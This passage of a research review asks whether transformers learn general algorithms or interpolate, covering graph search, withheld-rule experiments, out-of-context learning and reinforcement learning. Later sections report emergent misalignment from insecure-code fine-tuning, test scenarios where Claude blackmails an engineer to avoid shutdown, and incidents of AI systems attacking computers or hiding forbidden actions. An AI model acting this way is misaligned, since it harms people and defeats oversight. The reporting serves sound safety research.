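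The same analysis suggests why models end up using the general method. Memorising means storing every two-step answer separately, while the general method stores each single fact at most twice. Weight decay, a training setting that penalises large weights, favours the solution that stores less. When Wang and colleagues increased weight decay, the models switched to the general method sooner. They also switched sooner when the data contained more two-step examples per single fact, but the total amount of data made no difference.

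If missing copies are the problem, using the same weights in the lower and upper layers should help, because the second lookup can then draw on the same stored facts as the first. When Wang and colleagues made the first four layers share their weights with the last four, the model did learn to combine the withheld facts, though slowly. *Loop, Think, & Generalize* (Kohli, Parthasarathy and colleagues, 2026) confirmed this with a cleaner comparison. A four-layer block run twice with the same weights learned to combine withheld facts, while an ordinary eight-layer model, which does the same amount of computation, never did. However, *Is Grokking Worthwhile?* (2026) found that some models that show the late jump still do not use a general mechanism, so the jump alone is not proof of one.

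All of this concerns answers in a single pass, and a model that writes "Michelle" down first avoids the problem.

### Learning to search a graph

A network starts from random weights and improves by picking up partial hints about the answer, so training can fail to make progress when those hints are too hard to find. Abbe and colleagues define a task's globality degree as, roughly, the smallest number of tokens a learner must consider together to get any hint beyond how often each token occurs. They argue that transformers cannot efficiently learn tasks with a high globality degree, and call this the globality barrier. In one of their tasks, a set of links forms either one ring of 2n points or two separate rings of n, and the model has to determine whether two given points are connected. Fewer than n of the links give practically no information about the answer.

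Giving the models blank space for working did not overcome this limit. Training them on worked intermediate steps did, because each step depends on only a few tokens, but these models did not always solve problems longer than those in training. The inductive scratchpad worked better. It restricts each step to the question and the previous step's result, so the model learns a single update and repeats it. On some arithmetic tasks, models using this format solved problems up to six times as long as those they were trained on.

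In *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search*, Saparov and colleagues (2024) studied a similar problem. Their models received a network of one-way links, a start and a goal, and had to name the next point on a path to the goal. In randomly generated networks, the goal is usually only a step or two away, and a model trained on them did badly when the goal was further off, even at distances that had occurred in its training data. The researchers then built a training set in which all distances occurred equally often and simple tricks did not work. A six-layer model trained on this set solved almost every problem, including ones from the other sets.

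They also worked out how the model did this. For every point at once, it stores the set of other points reachable from that point. Each layer merges these sets, so the distance covered can double with each layer. This is a real search algorithm, which the model learned in training without anyone programming it. But a model trained on searches of up to 12 steps could handle no more than 14.

With the model size fixed, the share of training runs that succeeded fell towards zero as the graphs grew. Neither using bigger models nor letting the model write out its search step by step reliably fixed this. Saparov and colleagues concluded that scale alone would probably not give transformers robust search. But their networks were tiny and were trained only on graphs, so this is weak evidence about large language models.

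Training examples that are too hard can lead a transformer to learn a shortcut instead of the true algorithm. Ye, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity*, proved that a simplified transformer with L layers can decide whether two points are connected as long as no shortest path is longer than 3ᴸ links (9 links for two layers, 27 for three). Training on graphs within this limit led to the true algorithm, while graphs beyond it pushed the model towards a shortcut based on how many links each point has. Standard transformers also learned the exact algorithm when the team removed graphs beyond the limit from the training data. Training examples therefore have to be long enough to reveal the rule but still within what the model can solve. The type of graph also matters. *Transformers Can Learn Connectivity in Some Graphs but Not Others*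 (2025) reports near-perfect accuracy on grids and poor generalisation on graphs made of separate chains.

### Random weights and next-token training

Transformers can carry out some useful procedures even when their inner layers are untrained. In *Algorithmic Capabilities of Random Transformers*, Zhong and Andreas (2024) left all the inner layers at their random starting values and trained only the embeddings, which turn tokens into rows of numbers, and the unembeddings, which turn the final rows back into token probabilities. These models reached perfect accuracy on all four tasks in the study, which included addition modulo a fixed number and checking whether brackets balance. For modular addition, the learned embeddings arranged the numbers in circles, as they do in fully trained transformers.

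A large random network evidently contains many possible computations, and training can extract an algorithm by adjusting how information enters the network and how it is read out. For such tasks, learning an algorithm is closer to selecting one than to building one. The four tasks are simple, and no similar result is known for a procedure as complicated as merge sort.

The usual training objective, predicting the next token, also biases which algorithms a model learns. *Roll the dice & look before you leap* (Nagarajan et al., 2025) tested this with small tasks that require new outputs. In one, the model learns about a set of parents and children and then has to produce an unseen pair of siblings followed by their parent. The sensible plan is to choose the parent first and then two of its children. But during training the model is always given both siblings before it has to predict the parent,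 so it can infer the parent from them and gets little practice at planning the whole answer.

Models trained to predict several tokens together produced more varied and original answers. Nagarajan and colleagues also put random text in front of each training example and varied this text at inference time, which produced variety about as well as the standard method of picking each output token partly at random. Their results show a weakness in how models learn from finished answers, but don't establish a limit on what a model could do if it wrote out a plan first.

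### What looping the layers gains

A looped transformer runs the same block of layers several times before it produces a token, so it can perform more sequential steps without more weights. In *Looped Transformers for Length Generalization*, Fan, Du and colleagues (2024) trained such models with more loops for longer problems. The looped models generalised to longer inputs better than the other methods tested on copying, parity and addition, tasks where ordinary transformers have difficulty doing so.

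That method relies on knowing how many steps a problem needs. Kohli and colleagues instead varied the number of loops at random during training. The models had to follow a chain of facts, as in "the employer of the sister of the wife of X". Models trained on chains of up to 12 facts could follow chains of 19, but only when they ran more loops than in training. One model needed over 1.3 million training steps to master chains of four, and then quickly learned chains of up to 19. Finding the rule seems to have been harder than extending it to longer chains. Extra loops stopped helping after a while, and too many turned correct answers into wrong ones.

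*Beyond the Training Horizon* (Liang, Jin and Pan, 2026) examined the internals of both kinds of looped model. In the kind that Fan and colleagues designed, the current result stays in one place while attention moves to the next operation with each loop. When Liang and colleagues replaced the stored result with one from a different problem, the model applied the next operation to the replacement, even at steps beyond any in training. This is good evidence that the model reuses a general step, since a model that blended similar training answers would not do this. The model learned that step in training, and the additional loops only repeat it.

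On much longer chains, the stored results become unreliable, and the models rarely correct their errors. Liang and colleagues also found that the model sometimes answered long chains correctly even though it had skipped some intermediate results. This can work because some operations give the same output for many inputs, so the earlier steps no longer affect the answer. Kohli and colleagues designed their facts to prevent such shortcuts.

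## Rules and programs withheld from training

Looped models can keep applying a step they practised in training, but a step that no training example shows is harder to learn. Researchers test this by leaving something out of the training data, such as one entry of a rule, a pair of operations or a whole kind of program, then checking whether the trained model can supply it.

### A rule with one entry missing

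Gray trained two-layer transformers on a cellular automaton, a row of cells, each 0 or 1, that changes step by step. A fixed rule computes each cell's next value from its current value and those of the two cells beside it. Gray's main rule is XOR on three bits (1 if an odd number of them are 1). The rule has eight entries, one for each pattern of three cells. Suppose the entry for 101 is missing from the training data:

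| Pattern | Output | Bits that differ from 101 |
|---|---|---|
| 101 | 0 (withheld) | 0 |
| 001, 111, 100 | 1 | 1 |
| 000, 011, 110 | 0 | 2 |
| 010 | 1 | 3 |

The correct output for 101 is 0, but the three most similar patterns all give 1, so copying the nearest neighbours gives the wrong answer. Looking further away doesn't help. If all seven known patterns vote, 1 wins by four to three. More generally, give each pattern that differs from 101 in d bits a vote of weight w(d), where closer patterns count at least as much as distant ones. The votes for 0 minus the votes for 1 then come to

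3w(2) − 3w(1) − w(3),

which is never above zero, because w(2) is at most w(1). No such weighting can favour the right answer. A similar proof covers decision trees, which sort cases into groups by asking yes-or-no questions. Whatever group of known patterns 101 ends up in, the group contains one more pattern with output 1 than with output 0.

A transformer can find the answer another way, from its effect on later rows of the automaton. Gray's models received a random row of about a hundred cells and predicted the next four rows, using each predicted row as the input for the next. Wherever 101 occurred, training ignored the prediction for the centre cell, so the models got no direct feedback on it. For example, the three middle cells of 0 1 0 1 1 should become 1, 0 and 0 in the next row, and training ignores the centre one. In the row after that, the centre cell should become 1, because the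 pattern there is now 100, and training does check this prediction. A model that had wrongly turned 101 into 1 would have 110 there instead and would predict 0. It can't remove that error without either changing what it does with 101 or making correct predictions wrong.

Gray confirmed with an exact equation solver that two predicted rows always contained enough information to work out the missing values, while a single row never did.

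The models inferred the missing entry only some of the time. Gray counted a run as a success if the model got at least 70% of the withheld cells right. After 50 passes through the training data, only 8 of 80 runs had succeeded, all with 101 or 010 as the withheld pattern. Gray then trained new models for 220 passes for each of the six patterns that had never succeeded, and 47 of 60 runs succeeded. Every run succeeded for four of these patterns, but only three of ten did for 000 and four of ten for 111. Even when the data fully determine an answer, a transformer may need a lot of training to learn it and may still fail. The best models reached 100%, and in two of them Gray confirmed that the network computes XOR, with the result appearing only after the second layer.

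A wider rule shows how the information reaches the model. This rule looks at five cells, so it has 32 entries, and Gray withheld eight of them. When training could trace an error in a later row back to the earlier prediction that caused it, the models got 96.7% of the withheld cells right on average, and all ten runs succeeded. Models that learned to predict only one row ahead got 63.1%, hardly better than the 62.5% you get by always guessing the most common withheld output. Predicting several rows was not enough by itself, either. If the models rounded each predicted cell to 0 or 1 before passing it on, which makes errors harder to trace, the average was 65.5%. (Gray's impossibility proof doesn't cover this wider rule, so the 96.7% alone is not evidence against similarity.)

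The models also need to see enough of the entries. When 14 of the 32 were missing, the models still recovered nearly all the missing entries, but when 16 were missing, every run failed. For another five-cell rule, whose entries constrain one another more tightly, recovery still worked with 24 missing.

Training can therefore teach a model a rule entry that no example shows, as long as other examples depend on it. Gray suggests that this might happen on a larger scale in language models, because their training text is full of measurements, calculations and proofs that follow from underlying rules. This is still speculation, and Gray notes that such text is much noisier than a cellular automaton. Language models also receive the actual preceding text at each position during training, whereas Gray's models had to continue from their own uncertain predictions, which provided the signal for learning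 the missing entry. Gray's models did all of this learning during training, not at inference time.

### A pair of operations never seen together

Gray's second experiment used ordinary next-token training and withheld a combination of operations. The task uses seven operations on whole numbers from 0 to 63, such as bitwise XOR and OR. The model receives five numbers. The first four record a calculation without naming its operations. One operation combines the first two numbers, and another combines the result with the third to give the fourth. The model has to identify both operations and apply the second one to the fifth number.

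For example, if the model is given 13, 10, 18, 23 and 8, the only pair of operations that fits is XOR followed by OR, because 13 XOR 10 is 7 and 7 OR 18 is 23. The model should then write that 13 XOR 10 is 7 and that 7 OR 8 is 15. Gray left one of the 49 ordered pairs of operations out of the training data, tested the model on it, and repeated this for every pair.

The models solved an average of 41.8% of the problems with the withheld pair, and averages for individual pairs ranged from 9.2% to 73.2%. The best similarity-based method solved 4.3%, and two others solved none. The models did much worse when they had to name the operations without writing the intermediate results. On the four pairs Gray examined closely, their accuracy fell from 28–73% to 6–33%.

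This is closer to the question about inference time, because the withheld pair first appears after the model's weights are fixed. Only the combination is new, though, since the model was trained on both operations in other pairs. A simple systematic method also does far better than the transformer. It works out a table for each operation from the training examples, then tries all 49 pairs. It got at least 99% right on the seven pairs for which Gray lists results. The training data contained practically everything needed, but the transformers reliably used less than half of it.

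### Programs unlike those in training

Gray's tests withhold a single item from a small, closed system. The arithmetic programs that Voigt and colleagues used allow broader tests. Each program takes one number x and applies at most six operations, chosen from the four arithmetic operations, sine, cosine, exponentials, logarithms and square roots. Programs have no built-in constants but can make some (exp(x − x) is 1, for instance). The model received 1,000 input-output pairs for each program.

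Voigt and colleagues measured the distance between programs in two ways:

- For distance in behaviour, they ran each program on a fixed set of inputs, rescaled the outputs so that only the shape of the curve counted, and compressed the result to 32 numbers.
- For distance in structure, they drew each program as a tree of operations, counted the small fragments that the tree contains, and compressed these counts to 32 numbers as well.

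Two programs can be close by one distance and far apart by the other. The programs x × x − x and x × (x − exp(x − x)) always give the same output but have quite different trees. Changing a single operation, on the other hand, can make a program behave completely differently.

These distances let them separate two kinds of unfamiliarity. In one set of experiments, training and test programs were drawn from the same set of possible programs, but some kinds were much more common in training than in testing. A model whose training programs were spread evenly over different behaviours got 30.5% right at the first attempt on a test set built the same way, but only about 10% on the two other test sets. A model whose training programs were diverse in both behaviour and structure got about 19% on all three, so it did worse on the first test set but better on the other two. Similarly, Uselis, Dittadi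 and Oh (2025), in *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?*, found that vision models learned to combine familiar concepts in new ways when given more varied data, but not when given more data of the same sort.

Voigt and colleagues then tested programs outside the range covered by training, by training only on the 80% of programs closest to the centre of the structural or behavioural space and testing on the remaining 20%. New behaviour made no difference, but new structure cut first-attempt accuracy by about 30%. Allowing ten attempts helped but left most of the gap, with the models getting 41.6% right on familiar structures and 30.5% on unfamiliar ones. The structurally new programs used the same operations as the training programs in unusual arrangements, so a programmer would probably find them less novel than merge sort would be to someone who had never seen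 recursion.

In a stricter version of the experiment, the training set contained only the shortest program for each behaviour. Accuracy fell to 0.4% on familiar structures and 0.2% on unfamiliar ones. This training set was also ten times smaller, which could account for much of the drop, so the result is not clear evidence that the models had relied on seeing several programs for the same function.

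Larger models did better in all of these tests, but the gains were log-linear, meaning that each doubling of computing power added about the same number of percentage points. The gap between familiar and unfamiliar structures did not close. Voigt and colleagues interpret this as a basic weakness of the architecture, which goes further than the evidence because their largest models had eight layers and took about a day to train on one graphics card.

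The models also had to write each program directly, with no chain of thought and no way to run it. This matters a lot because a candidate program can be checked against 1,000 examples in an instant. Very few of the failed programs had faulty syntax, and many came close to the target curve, so a model could try to repair them if given their outputs. Voigt and colleagues recommend combining transformers with a search procedure that tries unusual structures.

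### The earlier case for pattern matching

The view that transformers match patterns when they appear to follow an algorithm owes much to *Faith and Fate*, by Dziri, Lu and colleagues (2023). They broke problems down into steps. To multiply 49 by 7, for example, you work out 7 × 9 = 63, carry the 6, work out 7 × 4 = 28 and add the 6, which gives 343. GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, got only 59% of multiplications of two three-digit numbers right. They also fine-tuned the older GPT-3, training it further on about 1.8 million multiplications. It became almost perfect on problems of the sizes it had practised but failed on larger ones, and training on worked steps didn't fix this. They kept training well past the point where accuracy levelled off, at a cost of about $90,000, but saw no late jump in accuracy.

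Dziri and colleagues then checked which partial computations had occurred in the training data. Those from problems the model solved appeared there much more often than those from problems it got wrong. The researchers concluded that the model mostly recognises pieces of computation and strings them together. The correlation fits that account, but a model using a general but unreliable procedure would probably show it too, since it would make fewer mistakes on steps it had practised more. Stronger evidence comes from multiplications of a four-digit by a two-digit number, a size missing from training. There, 82.3% of the correct final answers came after working that contained at least one error, so those answers can't simply have followed from the written steps.

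Later work attributes the failure more to the training method than to the transformer. *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?* (2025) analyses a model that did learn multi-digit multiplication through implicit chain of thought, a method in which developers start with written steps and gradually remove them. The model used the right input digits for each digit of the answer, however far away they were. The paper concludes that standard training does not lead a model to learn these long-range connections. The layout of the problem also matters. According to *On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication* (2026), if you arrange the products of digits in a two-dimensional grid, every step involves only neighbouring cells, and a network with 321 weights is enough. Because that network was built around the grid, the result is evidence about multiplication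 more than about transformers.

The failure on larger problems is partly a failure of length generalisation, which worked steps can improve under the right conditions, as they did in the MicroPy experiment.

Gray presents the XOR result as a counterexample to Dziri and colleagues, because no training example contains the missing computation. Whether it is a counterexample depends on what counts as matching. *Characterizing Pattern Matching and Its Limits on Compositional Task Structures* (2025) treats two fragments as interchangeable if swapping them doesn't change the output in the observed cases. Under this definition, a model that relies on matching can handle only inputs that such swaps can turn into a training example.

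By this definition, matching could have solved Gray's problem, at least if one shared case is enough evidence. When the third bit is 0, the fragments 10 and 01 both lead to the output 1. Swapping them turns the withheld 101 into 011, whose output is 0, and that is the right answer. Gray's proof therefore rules out methods that compare patterns by the number of bits they share, but not every method that people might call pattern matching. (The transformers don't seem to have used this shortcut. On the wider rule, those that trained on single rows saw all the visible entries and still did no better than guessing.)

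### Learning the parts and learning the whole

Thomm, Camposampiero and colleagues (2024), in *Limits of Transformer Language Models on Learning to Compose Algorithms*, found that transformers needed many new examples to learn a task built from familiar parts. You would expect them to need few if they had learned reusable procedures. In one of the tasks, the model starts from a given word and repeatedly jumps to the word whose first two characters match the current word's last two. At each stop it writes down the word to the right, but it makes the next jump from the matched word. The training data also included simpler tasks, such as copying the words and following the jumps, that together covered every operation needed.

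A model with 150 million weights learned a set of simpler tasks, but it needed about a million examples to learn a word-jumping task that combined them, roughly ten times as many as all the simpler tasks together. Leaving the simpler tasks out of the training data made no significant difference, so the model had apparently learned the combined task from scratch. Results were similar for three other combined tasks, including multiplication. A small search program that was given the simpler tasks as ready-made building blocks learned the word-jumping task from a single example.

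Thomm and colleagues also found that a model needed less data when it was trained on the intermediate steps. They trained some middle layers of a smaller model to predict which word the model should attend to. This model learned the task from 300,000 examples, while the larger model, trained without this help, scored zero with the same number.

*Scaling can lead to compositional generalization* limits how far this result reaches. In that paper, Redhardt, Akram and Schug (2025) report that ordinary networks do learn to combine known parts once they have enough data and enough weights. The condition in *Scaling can lead to compositional generalization* is that the training examples cover the range of possible tasks well enough. This is compatible with what Thomm and colleagues measured, since their model did learn the combined task in the end. What they showed is that it learned wastefully.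 (Learning from rewarded attempts may behave differently from learning from examples.)

*Evaluating Compositional Generalization in Transformers* (Pruthi, D'Amour and colleagues, 2026), the most detailed later study, explains why experiments on new combinations have given such different results. The researchers trained small transformers to apply sequences of functions to short strings of letters and tested them on new sequences. Some models learned only from the final outputs, while others learned to write the result after each function.

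Two different sequences of operations can give the same result. For example, sorting the letters of a string and then picking the most frequent one gives the same letter as picking it first and sorting afterwards. A model that has seen one order in training can succeed on the other without combining the operations itself. Pruthi and colleagues found that this explained most of the success of the models trained on final outputs. As the share of test sequences with an equivalent in the training data rose from none to all, these models' accuracy rose from near zero to between 70% and 80%.

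The experiments also used functions that replace each letter according to a random table, so practically every sequence of functions does something different. Models trained on final outputs scored exactly zero on new sequences of these functions, even those with only two functions. Models that wrote out each step remained almost perfect if each function had appeared in similar positions during training, but they made mistakes when a function was in a position where it had rarely or never appeared.

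This result supports what Dziri and colleagues say about models that answer directly, but contradicts their more general claim that training on written steps doesn't help. It also seems to conflict with Voigt and colleagues' finding that new behaviour made no difference, probably because the tasks differ. Voigt and colleagues' models wrote a program one operation at a time and never had to run it, whereas these models had to carry out the whole sequence in their activations and give only the result.

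### From small models to large ones

Large language models consist of the same attention steps and small networks as Gray's two-layer transformers, so the small models' success implies that large ones can also represent a rule entry that no example showed. That success does not establish whether training on ordinary text leads them to do so.

Failures generalize less well to other models, because they can come from too few layers, too little data or the lack of written steps. In Thomm and colleagues' tests, for example, no style of prompt got GPT-4 to solve the word-jumping task without tools, even when the prompt described the method and included worked examples. OpenAI's next kind of model, o1-preview, which reasons at length before it answers, reached 70% when given a description of the method, but it still could not work out the task from examples alone.

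Small models are most useful for finding conditions that researchers can then test in larger ones. Pruthi and colleagues found similar patterns in 12-layer transformers and, for equivalent sequences, in Gemma 3-1B, a Google model with about a billion weights. They then fine-tuned Llama 3-8B, an eight-billion-weight Meta model, to predict the outputs of real Python programs. Its accuracy rose substantially when the fine-tuning data included other programs that compute the same function, and very little when it didn't. Replacing the function names with random strings made no difference, so the model wasn't just recognising the names.

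This test is less controlled than the ones on small models, because the programs differed in many ways at once and nobody outside Meta knows exactly what Llama had been trained on.

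## Training a behaviour without showing examples of it

If language models can only interpolate, developers can instil a behaviour only with training data that represent it. To teach a model to answer every question in German, for example, you can demonstrate the behaviour by training the model on questions with German answers. Or you can only describe it, by training the model on statements that a certain assistant answers in German, without including any German answers. In some experiments, models have also picked up behaviour that their new training data neither demonstrated nor described. All of these models had already read an enormous amount of text in pretraining, so it matters whether a behaviour was missing only from the new data or from everything the model had ever seen.

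### A behaviour that is only described

In *Taken out of context*, Berglund, Stickland and colleagues (2023) tested whether a model can learn a behaviour from a description alone. They were looking for out-of-context reasoning, in which a model responds to a prompt by using facts from its training that the prompt doesn't contain, without writing out any steps.

Researchers invented seven chatbots and gave each one a task. Pangolin answers in German, for example, and Aardvark gives a country's international calling code. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-3, an OpenAI base model with 175 billion weights, on 300 copies of a description of each chatbot. The test prompts named a chatbot and asked a question such as "What's the weather like today?" For Pangolin, any answer in German counted as correct. Across the seven tasks, the model got at most 6% right, compared with 2% before fine-tuning, and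 the researchers attributed this difference to noise in the scoring.

Accuracy rose to 17% when 300 paraphrases replaced the identical copies of the descriptions (one was "Want German? Talk to Pangolin"), although the paraphrases contained no examples of the tasks. This may be partly because models learn a fact in the order in which a sentence states it. Berglund and colleagues found that training a model on "X is the mayor of Y" did not make it more likely to complete "The mayor of Y is" with X's name.

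Even small models learned to recite the descriptions in response to new prompts. Acting on them was harder, especially when the prompt named only the company behind the chatbot, so that the model had to combine two facts. The best model got 9% right in that case.

A description that rarely changes a model's behaviour can still make a big difference when the model is trained with rewards. In another experiment, the researchers asked a smaller model for film reviews and rewarded a positive tone. They gave a reward ten times as large for replying in German. The prompt mentioned Pangolin but not replying in German. After 500 training steps, a model trained on descriptions of Pangolin replied in German 88% of the time, while one trained without them never received the larger reward.

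GPT-3 could already use German, so training on the description only had to link a name to an existing skill. Berglund and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest that tasks with no examples in pretraining would be a harder test.

### A rule that no document states

In *Connecting the Dots*, Treutlein, Choi and colleagues (2024) left out even the description. They fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on statements such as that the distance between "City 50337" and Sydney is 16,900 km. The label stood for Paris, but no training document stated this. They used only known cities at least 2,000 km from the hidden one and added noise to the distances. After about 5,000 statements for each of five hidden cities, the models named the right city 56% of the time on average, without any written reasoning. The models could also often pick out a typical local food.

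As with the XOR entry that Gray withheld, the training data never included the missing fact, but many examples depended on it. The models seem to have worked it out during training, because a model without this fine-tuning essentially failed when given up to 200 of the statements in its prompt. That comparison puts learning from the prompt at some disadvantage, since the models were not allowed to reason in writing.

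In another experiment, which is closer to learning an algorithm, Treutlein and colleagues gave 19 simple arithmetic functions random six-letter names. About half the training examples showed a function's output for a single input, and the rest combined some of the functions with each other or with whole numbers. When asked what a function did, the models could write a correct Python definition for most of the simple ones, such as x + 14, and could also work backwards from an output to its input. They also managed functions like x + 883, which are much rarer in ordinary text. They had more trouble with functions that both multiply and add. When they had to apply one learned function to the result of another, they beat the baseline by only 6 percentage points, even though the researchers had trained them to do this with some other functions.

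So a model can write out a procedure that doesn't appear in any training document. But GPT-3.5 could already do addition and write Python, and fine-tuning probably just attached each new name to one of the many functions it could already write.

*Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) studies the opposite inference, from examples of a behaviour back to facts that a model read earlier in training. It also cites 2025 work in which models fine-tuned to behave a certain way could describe that behaviour, although nobody had described it to them. By 2026, training on descriptions was no longer limited to invented chatbots, and Anthropic was using it to shape its commercial Claude models.

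### Bad conduct that the new data never showed

Emergent misalignment is broad bad behaviour that results from narrow training. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) summarises and builds on the original experiments by Betley and others (2025), who fine-tuned models on conversations in which the assistant supplied code with security holes. The models learned to write insecure code, but they also began to respond to general prompts in toxic ways. The effect was strongest in OpenAI's GPT-4o and in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, an openly available coding model.

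In a control experiment, fine-tuning on secure code did not have this effect, so training on code is not enough to produce it. In a second control, fine-tuning on insecure code did not produce the effect when the conversations presented the code as educational. This suggests that the models were responding to what the code implied about the assistant who wrote it.

According to the leading explanation, a model learns from pretraining text to write as all sorts of characters, including malicious ones. An assistant that gives people unsafe code without telling them is probably malicious, so training on such code makes the model more likely to write as a malicious character and to show that character's other behaviour too. An assistant that writes the same code for a lesson can be decent. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* puts more weight on the damage that narrow fine-tuning does to earlier safety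 training. On either account, the toxic answers most likely come from pretraining.

These experiments show that fine-tuning can produce behaviour that isn't represented in the fine-tuning data. They leave open whether the behaviour must be represented somewhere in training, since GPT-4o was certainly trained on many texts about villains.

### Teaching Claude why

The same mechanism might also make a good character more likely. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues tested this at Anthropic in *Teaching Claude Why* (2026). Their main tests were fictional situations in which a model acts as an agent with a strong goal and could achieve it unethically. In one, it can blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down. Claude Sonnet 4 took the unethical option in an average of 22% of runs across three such tests.

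Researchers first trained the model on scenarios much like the tests, in which the assistant always behaved well, but the results were surprisingly weak. Training worked much better when the assistant in the examples also explained its ethical reasons. The most efficient method used conversations in which a user faces a dilemma and asks for advice, so the assistant itself never faces one.

| Added training | Tokens | Unethical actions |
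|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Good conduct in scenarios like the tests | about 30 million | 15% |
| The same kind of scenarios, with ethical reasons | about 30 million | about 3% |
| More scenarios with ethical reasons | about 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users facing dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

Training on advice reduced misconduct in separate automated audits, which cover a much wider range of situations, but training on scenarios like the tests did not. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a commercial model trained on scenarios like the tests, similarly misbehaved more often than later models in situations far from its training, although it almost never resorted to blackmail.

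The quality of the advice mattered more than its topic. In the last step of preparing the data, Claude rewrote each answer to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act and why. Without this step, the rate of unethical actions was 19%, barely lower than with no added training.

Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on documents about the constitution and on fictional stories about AIs that behave well. In one set of experiments, the two together reduced blackmail from 65% to 19%, even though neither was specifically about blackmail. The improvements survived later reinforcement learning. Models that recalled the constitution more accurately also tended to blackmail less, so the training did more than teach them to recite it.

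The researchers think the bad behaviour came mainly from a gap in Claude's safety training, which at the time consisted almost entirely of ordinary chats. In an unfamiliar situation with tools, the model treated the prompt as the opening of a dramatic story and behaved as AIs often do in science fiction. Claude Sonnet 4 also misbehaved much more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. This fits the idea that training strengthens one character among many, but doesn't prove it. The researchers are unsure which features of the stories made them work.

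Seven months later, the same company published a more pessimistic assessment. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Lindsey also mentions real incidents in which Claude and other AI systems attacked other people's computer systems or tried to hide forbidden actions. The post describes a team's plans rather than an experiment, but it draws on work with much newer models than Claude Sonnet 4.

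The two accounts conflict less than they seem to. Kutasov and colleagues report the methods that worked best after many attempts, and the most obvious method generalised as poorly as Lindsey describes. Even their best models did not fully identify with Claude, since they gave different answers about Claude's beliefs than about their own.

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) gives some reason for optimism. In it, AI agents developed training methods against ten kinds of failure, such as deception and giving in to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safety training). The best methods also worked on a benchmark the agents had not used, in longer conversations and on models up to 4.7 times as large. But the agents could measure their progress because all ten failures already had public benchmarks, and Lindsey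 is also concerned about failures that nobody has thought to measure.

### Tracing answers back to pretraining

The idea that fine-tuning draws on pretraining would be more convincing if you could see which documents a model relies on. Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024), in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, estimated this for two models from the company Cohere, with 7 and 35 billion weights. In principle, you could remove one document from the training data, retrain the model and see how its answer changes. Doing this for millions of documents would be impossibly expensive, so they used an approximation called an influence function:

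influence of document x = −∇f(θ)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(x, θ)

Here θ is the model's weights, L is its prediction error on the document, and f measures how likely the model is to give the answer in question. The gradients ∇L and ∇f describe how the error and this likelihood change with the weights. H describes how the training error curves around the current weights, which determines how far a little extra emphasis on the document would move the weights. A high score means this movement would make the answer more likely.

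Ruis and colleagues scored how much each of five million pretraining documents influenced two models' answers to factual questions and to simple maths problems, such as (7 − 4) × 7 or the slope of a line through two points. The answer appeared in the 500 most influential documents for 55% of the factual questions with the smaller model and 30% with the larger one. For the maths problems, the figures were 7.4% and zero.

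The influential documents for maths questions mostly showed how to do a similar calculation. One of those for the slope problems contained JavaScript code that divides the difference in height by the horizontal distance. Documents explaining the slope calculation were among the 100 most influential for 16 of 20 slope questions in the smaller model and for all 20 in the larger one. A document that helped with one slope problem also tended to help with others that used different numbers, whereas the influential documents usually differed from one factual question to the next.

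The five million documents are only a sample of the pretraining data, so the answers to the maths problems may be in documents outside it. Ruis and colleagues consider this unlikely. For 13 of the 20 arithmetic problems, they found answers to individual steps elsewhere in the sample, and those documents were not especially influential. The method also relies on many approximations and treats the attention mechanism as fixed.

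This is good evidence that models don't solve such problems by looking up stored answers. They apply a procedure to new numbers, but their training text explained or demonstrated that procedure many times. Ruis and colleagues found little sign that the same documents helped with different types of problem. In *Procedural Pretraining* (2026), however, early training on abstract algorithmic tasks improved later learning from language, code and mathematics, which suggests that practice with procedures can help more broadly.

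### Selecting a behaviour and creating one

Nearly all of these results fit the view that training can easily select a behaviour that pretraining already covered but struggles to create a new one. GPT-3 had already learned German, GPT-3.5 had already learned about Paris and Python, and Claude had been trained on text about both ruthless and principled characters. About 5,000 distances were enough for a model to identify a city, but when Dziri and colleagues trained GPT-3 on 1.8 million multiplications, it still failed on larger numbers.

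The multiplication result also shows a problem with the word "covered". Explanations of long multiplication are all over the internet, so GPT-3's training text almost certainly included some, but a model can be trained on a procedure's description without being able to carry it out reliably. The reading is therefore more plausible if "covered" refers to what the model can do after pretraining rather than to what the text contains. Testing that claim requires measuring the ability before the new training starts, because otherwise any success could be attributed to an ability the model already had.

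The line between selecting and creating is also unclear, because a model that defines a function like x + 883 has combined familiar parts, perhaps in a way no document did.

Almost all of these experiments used behaviours that the model could already produce in some form, so they test whether training can select an existing behaviour much better than they test whether it can create a new one. Gray's small transformers, which had no pretraining, are an exception, though an unreliable one.

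A fair test would start with a model whose pretraining data are fully known, such as one trained on text from before 1931, and a procedure such as merge sort. Researchers would first check that the model cannot carry out merge sort even with a full description in the prompt. Then they would fine-tune it on a modest number of documents that describe merge sort without any worked examples. If the model could then merge-sort new lists with no description in the prompt, after about as little training as a familiar skill needs, the reading would be wrong. A procedure that a model learned only through rewards would also count against the reading, if the base model could not produce that procedure in any realistic number of attempts.

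## Whether reinforcement learning adds procedures the base model lacked

Reinforcement learning is the most likely way for a model to gain a procedure that its data did not contain, because the model makes its own training examples. Developers supply problems and a way to check answers, but nobody has to know how to solve them. Game-playing programs trained this way found new strategies and beat the best human players at Go. Training changes the weights, so a success would not strictly be invention at inference time. But training can only reward what the model has already written, so the model has to produce the first correct use of a new procedure with the weights it has at that point.

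### How the training works

In each round, the model receives a problem and writes several attempts at it. A checker gives each attempt a reward, usually 1 if the final answer is right or the program passes all its tests, and 0 otherwise. The update makes the successful attempts more likely and the others less likely, as *ReSyn* (2026) describes. GRPO, the method behind most of the experiments below, compares the attempts at one problem with each other. If 3 of 16 are correct, it adjusts the weights to make those three more likely. If all 16 fail, they have the same reward, so the model learns nothing from that problem.

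A model that solves a problem once in a thousand attempts has a 1.6% chance of solving it at least once in 16 attempts, so about 98% of 16-attempt training rounds on that problem contain no success to learn from. If the model never solves the problem, training on that problem alone will not help.

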